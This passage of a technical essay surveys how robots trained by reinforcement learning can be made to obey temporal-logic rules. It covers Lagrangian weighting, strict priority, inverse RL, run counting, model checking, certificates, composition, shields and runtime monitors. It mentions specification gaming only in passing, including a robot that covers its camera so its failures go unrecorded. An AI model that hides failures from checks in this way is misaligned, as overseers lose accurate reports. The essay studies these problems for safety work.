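maximise J(π) subject to P(π satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

where J(π) is the expected return and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Suppose a hospital robot must keep out of a ward where patients are sleeping, and its reward is the number of deliveries it makes in a day. It can follow one of three policies. The last three columns show the weighted score J + λP for different values of λ.

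| Policy | Probability of keeping the rule | Deliveries | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.999 | 10 | 109.9 | 1,009 | **10,000** |
| Normal | 0.99 | 40 | 139 | **1,030** | 9,940 |
| Hasty | 0.9 | 50 | **140** | 950 | 9,050 |

With δ at 0.05, the normal policy is the best of the three. Strict priority for the rule selects the careful policy, which makes 30 fewer deliveries a day but avoids about one failure every 111 days. Weighting can select any of the three, depending on λ.

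The Lagrangian method searches for λ during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes it as a common method for constrained problems. Here it amounts to solving

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) + λ[P(π satisfies φ) − (1 − δ)]

The algorithm raises λ when the policy breaks the rule more often than allowed and lowers it when the policy breaks the rule less often than that. The paper says that this converges to the optimal policy with unlimited data, because the constrained problem and the Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. But as with the foraging animal's risk budget, the same value doesn't guarantee the same policy. In the table, the hasty policy scores highest when λ is below about 111, which makes λ rise. Above 111, the normal policy scores highest and λ falls. Training can therefore alternate between the two policies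 forever, and the designer may stop it while the robot is hasty. The optimal policy is to choose between them at random each day, with a 4/9 chance of being hasty. This keeps the rule exactly 95% of the time and gives about 44.4 deliveries.

The method can also fail if the agent never satisfies the formula while exploring, and raising λ then has no effect. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that had to keep visiting red, yellow and green regions without entering a blue one, and could collect bonuses elsewhere. With a standard reward for satisfying the formula, the agent collected 103.4 in bonuses and never completed a circuit. With the paper's method, CyclER, which gives partial credit for each step around the circuit, the agent completed 2.0 circuits on average but collected only 45.3 in bonuses.

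They chose a fixed λ by trial and error. With λ at 200, the agent completed no circuits. With λ at 300, it completed two, but its bonuses fell from 69.6 to 37.2. They also prove that a large enough λ is equivalent to strict priority, for much the same reason that a large enough penalty for accidents can have that effect. In the hospital example, no policy makes over 40 more deliveries than the careful one, and every other policy's probability of keeping the rule is at least 0.009 lower. Any λ above 40/0.009, or about 4,444, therefore makes the careful policy best.

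Many algorithms limit the expected cost of violations instead of their probability. If every violation has a cost of 1, an average cost of at most 0.05 means that at most 5% of runs break the rule. Discounting weakens this limit. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a violation at step 100 has a cost of 0.37, so the same 0.05 limit would allow it in almost 14% of runs.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn violations of formulas into discounted costs of this kind. In one of their two test environments, a standard Lagrangian method ended with λ at 0, so the constraint no longer affected training. Its robot hit walls in 6.0% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the same algorithm without constraints. Two versions of their own method had rates of 4.3% and 4.7%. Each method had only three training runs, so these differences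 could be noise, but they provide no evidence that the constraints made the robot safer there. Collisions lowered the reward, but the formulas' costs did not measure them, so limiting those costs need not limit collisions.

Giving the rule strict priority over cost removes the need to choose λ. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) minimises cost only among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. In one example, a computer can send packets by two routes, and the rule is that nobody may interfere with them. On the first route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability p. If a received packet costs R and a stolen one costs S, the first route costs R and the second costs pS + (1 − p)R. The second is cheaper only if R is greater than S, so the designer would have to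 penalise delivery more than theft. With the rule as a constraint, the method chooses the second route whatever the costs, because only that route can satisfy the rule. A cost that depended on whether anyone had read the packet would also work, but the designer would have to think of it.

### Inferring a reward subject to a rule

A designer without a reward can infer one from demonstrations and still impose a formula. Wen's dissertation includes IRL algorithms that combine the two. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, do this for robots that see only part of their surroundings, a problem already set out in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021). They look for a reward and a policy that

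maximise H(π) subject to J(π) = J(expert) and P(π satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are, and maximising it serves the same purpose as in maximum-entropy IRL.

In the maze experiment, the expert could see everything, but the robot could see only the walls next to it. Without the formula, policies with no memory performed 57% worse when they learned from this expert than when they learned from one with a limited view. When the formula required the robot to avoid bad squares with probability at least 0.9, the expert's better view made almost no difference. This makes sense because an expert who can see a bad square may walk right past it, while a robot with a narrower view needs to be told to keep away.

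### When the sources disagree

Djeumou and colleagues also had an expert steer a simulated robot through a village ten times. The expert often drove on gravel, but the formula (¬gravel) U goal forbids gravel before the goal. The policy learned from demonstrations alone drove on gravel, and the one that also had the formula avoided it. The researchers knew that the gravel was a mistake because they had chosen the true reward themselves. A designer who finds such a conflict has to ask whether the expert was careless or knew of a good exception to the rule. (Djeumou and colleagues describe the formula as not requiring the robot to reach the goal, which is the common misreading of "until".)

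Other methods handle the expert's violation differently. Li and colleagues assume that every demonstration satisfies the formula. Puranic and colleagues try to penalise only the steps that broke the rule, so that other demonstrations can still support the rest of the run.

When an instruction leaves a case open, demonstrations can often settle it without contradicting the instruction. "Keep off the gravel" doesn't specify whether to prefer road or grass. The expert preferred the road, so an inferred reward can reflect that preference while the formula still forbids gravel. Similarly, if a driver always uses one of two identical petrol stations, recordings of their trips can show which one "the station" means.

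Rules that conflict are harder to combine. Suppose a robot must keep off gravel and arrive within ten minutes, but the only route fast enough crosses gravel. If the designer joins the rules with "and", every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the combined rule. Strict priority then ranks all policies equally on the task, and the Lagrangian method keeps raising λ without meeting its target. The designer has to keep the two rules separate and rank them, for instance by putting avoiding gravel first and punctuality second.

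Weighting always gives an answer, but it can be a strange one. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, maximise

total margin − λ × (sum of the differences between each pair of margins)

with λ between 0 and 1. This favours balanced behaviour. Margins of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both add up to 4, but their differences add up to 6 and 2, so the second run scores higher for any λ above 0. Now compare a run with margins of (−1, −1, −1) to one with (−1, 2, −1). The first scores −3 and the second −6λ. For any λ above 0.5, the objective prefers the run that breaks all three rules to the one that satisfies one of them and does no worse on the others.

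Strict priority is easier to explain, but it breaks the continuity axiom and relies on small differences in probability that are hard to measure. The normal hospital policy has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test days without a violation, so it could easily look as safe as the careful one.

The robot can also consider several interpretations and ask which is right, as the table-laying robot did. Suppose a lorry blocks the road and the robot can only wait or use the gravel. The expert once drove on gravel, so the robot assigns a 50% probability to the rule having an exception for blocked roads. If the penalty is 100 for driving on forbidden gravel, 10 for waiting needlessly and 1 for asking, then the expected penalty is 50 for driving, 5 for waiting and 1 for asking. With these penalties, asking is best whenever the probability of an exception is between 10% and 99%. I think asking is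 the most sensible response to an expert who breaks a rule, since neither the recording nor the rule contains the reason. But somebody has to be available to answer, and the designer still has to decide how bad each mistake would be.

### Which combinations keep a guarantee?

A proof about one part of a combination may not cover the whole.

| Combination | What its developers prove | What the proof needs or leaves out |
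| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict priority, Voloshin and colleagues | With high probability, nearly the highest satisfaction probability and nearly the lowest cost | Finitely many states, a simulator that can start anywhere and a known minimum transition probability |
| Large fixed λ, Shah and colleagues | The best policy for the weighted score also has the highest score for the formula | A known gap between the best policies and the rest, and training that finds the optimum |
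| Lagrangian method with a neural network, Zhang and colleagues | Training gets close to a point where small changes bring no further improvement | The policy there may still break the rule too often |
| IRL with a formula, Djeumou and colleagues | Convergence to a locally optimal policy | Known transition and observation probabilities |
| Refined formula, Ambadkar and colleagues | Any run that satisfies the new formula satisfies the old one | No promise that the agent will learn either formula |

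Djeumou and colleagues' algorithm heavily penalizes missing the required probability of satisfying the rules, but the final policy can still fall short. Because the algorithm is given the environment's probabilities, it can calculate how likely the policy is to satisfy the rules and detect any shortfall. Puranic and colleagues use test runs to check that the policy satisfies their rules.

The guarantee for strict priority can require many more samples than the algorithm needs in practice. In a version of Pac-Man, Voloshin and colleagues' theory required about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the parts of the game where the agent could satisfy the formula forever, but their algorithm found a good policy after 11.

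A designer can sometimes prove more about a particular task. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) derives a formula for converting a hard limit on the cost into a bound on true performance in its cleaning world. However, its algorithm uses a fixed λ, which discourages the agent from exceeding the limit but doesn't prevent it.

Learning from an LTL formula is difficult for most robots because their positions and joint angles vary continuously, and adding a reward or demonstrations doesn't remove that difficulty. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes guarantees for learning LTL tasks with continuous states and actions as an open problem, because such a robot may take infinitely long to settle into the behaviour that decides whether it satisfies the formula.

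## How can the task performance of a learned policy be established?

Most trained policies come without a guarantee from the learning algorithm, but a designer can still evaluate the finished policy. This is easier than learning because the policy no longer changes, and the designer only has to determine how often it satisfies the formula. The simplest way is to run the policy many times and count the successful runs.

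### Counting successful runs

Suppose a delivery robot completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If some runs fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough to estimate the satisfaction probability to within ε, with a probability of at most α of a larger error:

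n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

| What the tester wants to know with 95% confidence | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| Failure rate is below 1%, if no run fails | About 300 |
| Failure rate is below 0.1%, if no run fails | About 3,000 |
| Failure rate is below one in a million, if no run fails | About 3 million |
| Satisfaction probability to within 0.1 | 185 |
| Satisfaction probability to within 0.01 | About 18,400 |
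| Satisfaction probability to within 0.001 | About 1.8 million |

These numbers don't depend on the environment's size or transition probabilities, or on the policy's network. Testing therefore works as well for a policy with a billion weights as for a car with one bit of memory. But three million runs of one minute each would take a single robot almost six years, so testing alone can seldom rule out rare disasters.

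The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match those the policy will face in use. Three hundred runs in an empty corridor on one afternoon are weak evidence of how the policy will perform in a crowded corridor. Testing one version after another until one passes is also a mistake. If training produces 20 versions of a policy and each fails in 1% of runs, there is about a 63% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without failing. The tester should pick a version first and then test it on new runs.

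The tester must also be able to tell from a finite run whether the formula holds. No finite run can confirm "exactly one visit to the petrol station", so the tester would have to check "exactly one visit within 100 steps" instead, if that is close enough to the real task.

### What an average can hide

A satisfaction probability is an average, and a high average can hide failures that matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were capable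 of the tasks but not reliable at them.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

A robot that completes 97% of its deliveries has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 deliveries without a mistake, if its failures are independent. Another robot with the same success rate might always deliver to ordinary doors but never to glass ones, which account for 3% of deliveries. To tell the robots apart, a tester has to record results separately for each kind of door and do enough runs on each.

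### Calculating the probability from a model

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the satisfaction probability instead of estimating it. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking. A program combines the environment, the policy and the formula's automaton. Because the policy makes all the choices, only chance is left. If x(s) is the probability of success from the combined state s, then

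x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′)x(s′)

where x is 1 in states where success is certain and 0 where it is impossible. Suppose a robot at a doorstep gets over it with probability 0.9, stays where it is with probability 0.08 and falls with probability 0.02. Then x = 0.9 + 0.08x, so x = 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. The answer covers every possible number of attempts, so model checking can also deal with endless runs.

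When the designer has to learn the probabilities from data, treating observed frequencies as the true probabilities can be dangerous. Suppose a robot crosses a ramp 1,000 times without falling. A model built from frequencies would predict that it never falls. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability, puts the chance of a fall on each crossing between 0 and 0.37%. If the task involves 100 crossings, the chance of at least one fall could be as high as 31%. Even after 20,000 crossings without a fall, it could still be as high as 1.8%.

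*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) puts such an interval around every transition probability and calculates how well the policy does under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. If all the intervals contain the true values, the policy does at least that well. Each interval has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so a larger environment needs wider intervals or more data. Like many PAC learning algorithms, the method also needs to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for those that are.

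### Certificates

Model checkers usually work through a list of states, which is impossible if a robot's position can take infinitely many values. An alternative that needs no list is a certificate, a function of the state whose expected change at each step is enough to prove a property of the whole run.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4, or 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4, and it stops once it is within distance 1. The distance is a certificate. It falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the robot reaches the target with probability 1, after an average of 9/0.005 = 1,800 steps.

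A certificate can also bound the chance of an accident. Suppose there is a cliff three steps behind the robot's starting point. Let k be the number of steps the robot is behind its start, counted as negative when it is ahead, and let V = 3ᵏ. After one more step, the average value of V is

¾ × 3ᵏ⁻¹ + ¼ × 3ᵏ⁺¹ = 3ᵏ

so V doesn't change on average. It starts at 1, can't be negative and equals 27 at the cliff. If the robot fell in more than one run in 27, the average of V would have to be above 1. The chance of a fall is therefore at most 1/27, or 3.7%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the general form of this bound. If the certificate starts at 1 or less and is at least β wherever the system is unsafe, and it keeps falling on average until the system reaches its goal, the probability of success is at least 1 − 1/β. Guaranteeing 99% takes a β of 100.

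For a complicated robot, nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a neural network to be the certificate. A network that meets the conditions at a million sampled points could still break them between those points, so a separate program has to prove that they hold throughout a region. If the program finds a point where they fail, that point is added to the training data and training continues.

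The proof is usually the bottleneck. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind needs large networks, while the programs that check them can handle only simple architectures. Randomness makes scaling even harder, according to *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026). A failed search for a certificate is also hard to interpret, because the policy may be bad or the network may have missed a certificate that exists. *Training with Hard Constraints* describes designers who repeatedly retrain a policy and try again, with no clear guidance on what to improve.

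Reinforcement learning may already produce some of what is needed to establish task performance, because many algorithms estimate V(s), a policy's expected return from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, 1/(1 − γ) − V(s) is a certificate for an LTL formula. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step forever once it reaches its goal, and γ is 0.9. Its return is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these from 1/(1 − γ), which is 10, gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the certificate's value falls as the robot approaches the goal.

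The theorem covers continuous states, but it requires a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 and, roughly, doesn't take too long on average to make progress. The experiments used a small grid world, where the researchers could calculate the returns exactly and confirm the satisfaction probabilities with the model checker PRISM. A neural network's estimates of the return contain errors that could violate the certificate's conditions, so the estimates would still need a separate check.

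### Building a guarantee from parts

A designer can also divide a task into subtasks, establish how reliable each one is, and combine the results. Suppose a robot has to pass through three rooms, and the policy for each room succeeds with probability at least 0.98. The whole task then succeeds with probability at least

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941

This falls short of a 95% target, for which each policy would need about 0.983.

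Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. Each subtask has entry conditions, exit conditions and a time limit, and every place where one policy can finish must be a valid starting point for the next. The result does not require failures in different rooms to be independent, because each policy must reach its minimum success probability from every permitted starting point, however the robot got there.

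Neary and colleagues tested their method on a labyrinth with 1,600 states, in which each action failed 10% of the time. The robot had to reach the goal without touching lava, with probability at least 0.95. The program first planned a short route through two lava rooms. The policy for one of those rooms needed a success rate of 0.97 but had levelled off at 0.88 after 500,000 training steps. The program then switched to a route around the lava, made up of five other subtasks that each had a target success rate of about 0.99, and met the overall target. The whole process took fewer than two million training steps, compared with about thirty million for a single policy for the entire labyrinth. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since their system was given the division of the task into rooms in advance.

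The method also worked when the robot saw only images of its surroundings, and in a simulation where it had to roll a ball through the labyrinth. So the method can handle environments far too complicated for a model checker to analyse directly.

The weak point is the evidence about each room. Neary and colleagues estimated each success rate from 300 runs that began at randomly chosen entry points, and they accept that these estimates are rough. The runs measure the average success rate over the entry points, but the theorem requires the rate at the worst one. Even if all 300 runs had succeeded in each of the five rooms and every entry point were equally good, the separate bounds would guarantee a success rate of only about 92.6% for the whole route, with 95% confidence. Testing the whole route directly would take 59 runs, all successful, to establish a success rate of at least 95% with the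 same confidence. Composition is more useful when a designer rearranges the rooms. Neary and colleagues used their program to predict correctly that the existing policies would meet the target in a new labyrinth, without first running them there.

### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks actions which could lead to a violation of a safety formula, whatever the policy wants to do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Part of the formula is

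G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres may therefore enter before it can close the valve again. From a level of 93, the tank can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93, several seconds before the level could become unsafe.

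To find such limits, a program models the problem as a game against an environment that always produces the most harmful flow. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The program finds the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of them. This calculation requires the range of possible flows, but not how likely each flow is or how much energy the heater uses. A shield can therefore be feasible even when the full environment is too complicated to model.

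The shield protects the tank during training and has to stay on afterwards. If it replaces a dangerous action with a safe one and the agent gets the reward for the safe one, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the dangerous action. A shield also can't make an agent complete its task. For example, it could stop the petrol-station car from making a second visit, but it couldn't ensure that the car visits at all.

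Often no action is perfectly safe, so the designer has to permit some risk, which makes shields much harder to design. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk in every environment and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends a robot to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the designer permits a 50% risk. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always falls. When a robot tries to take the shortcut in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second, so it can't distinguish a safe policy from the unsafe one.

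Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent divide its risk budget between the rooms before it knows which one it will enter, for instance 100% for the first and 0% for the second. Their shield can then permit every policy that is safe under the worst probabilities in the learned intervals.

Older shields for risky environments block individual actions that raise the risk too much, but they don't limit the total risk. In one test by Heck and colleagues, an agent had to serve requests before a battery ran out, with a permitted risk of 1%. With an older type of shield, the risk was 47.9%. One of their new shields kept it to 1.0% and still allowed 79% of the agent's actions. Their other test environments were grids, the largest 21 by 15 squares.

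Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. When data were limited, shields built from observed frequencies often missed the required safety level, while shields built from intervals met it but earned lower rewards. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from the smaller samples were too wide for the program to build a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, and even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be 18%, so the proof is much better evidence of safety than the tests.

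Someone still has to supply the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates one automatically from a simulated grid world, so the user never has to write or read it. This works because the simulator already contains the rules of its world. A real warehouse has no such set of rules, so its owner would have to collect data or make cautious assumptions.

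### Errors that a check can miss

The real environment may differ from the one in the proof. Suppose that in Giacobbe and colleagues' robot example, part of the hill is steeper than the designer assumed, and at the steepest point the robot slips back with probability 3/4 instead of 1/4. At that point it moves away from the target by 0.005 per step on average, so the certificate no longer proves that it will arrive.

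They propose a program that watches for this while the robot runs. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on slips. Under one betting rule, each slip multiplies the stake by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips at most a quarter of the time, the stake can't grow on average. By the same argument as for the cliff, an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the robot runs. If the program starts betting at the steepest point, it will typically raise the alarm after about 15 steps. It can also open new bets as it goes, so that losses on easy ground don't delay an alarm.

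The 5% limits false alarms but not missed changes. The program also needs several steps to gather evidence, so its alarm comes too late if the first sign of a change is a fall.

Errors in the labelling function affect every method. If a detector misses 30% of failures at random, 300 runs without a reported failure bound the true failure rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. If it misses every failure of one kind, as when an office robot covers its camera, more runs won't reveal those failures. Similarly, if the water tank's sensor read 7 litres too low, the shield would let the agent open the valve when the tank was already full.

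Wen argues that formal specifications can serve as reliable criteria for a learned policy even when the reward function is poor. That is a good reason to check policies against a formula, but the result can mislead if the formula doesn't capture the task. Given the formula for exactly one visit, a model checker would correctly report a probability of 1 for a car that drives in and straight out again without filling up, and a million test runs scored with the same formula would all count as successes. A person who knew what the car was for would notice the mistake after watching one run.
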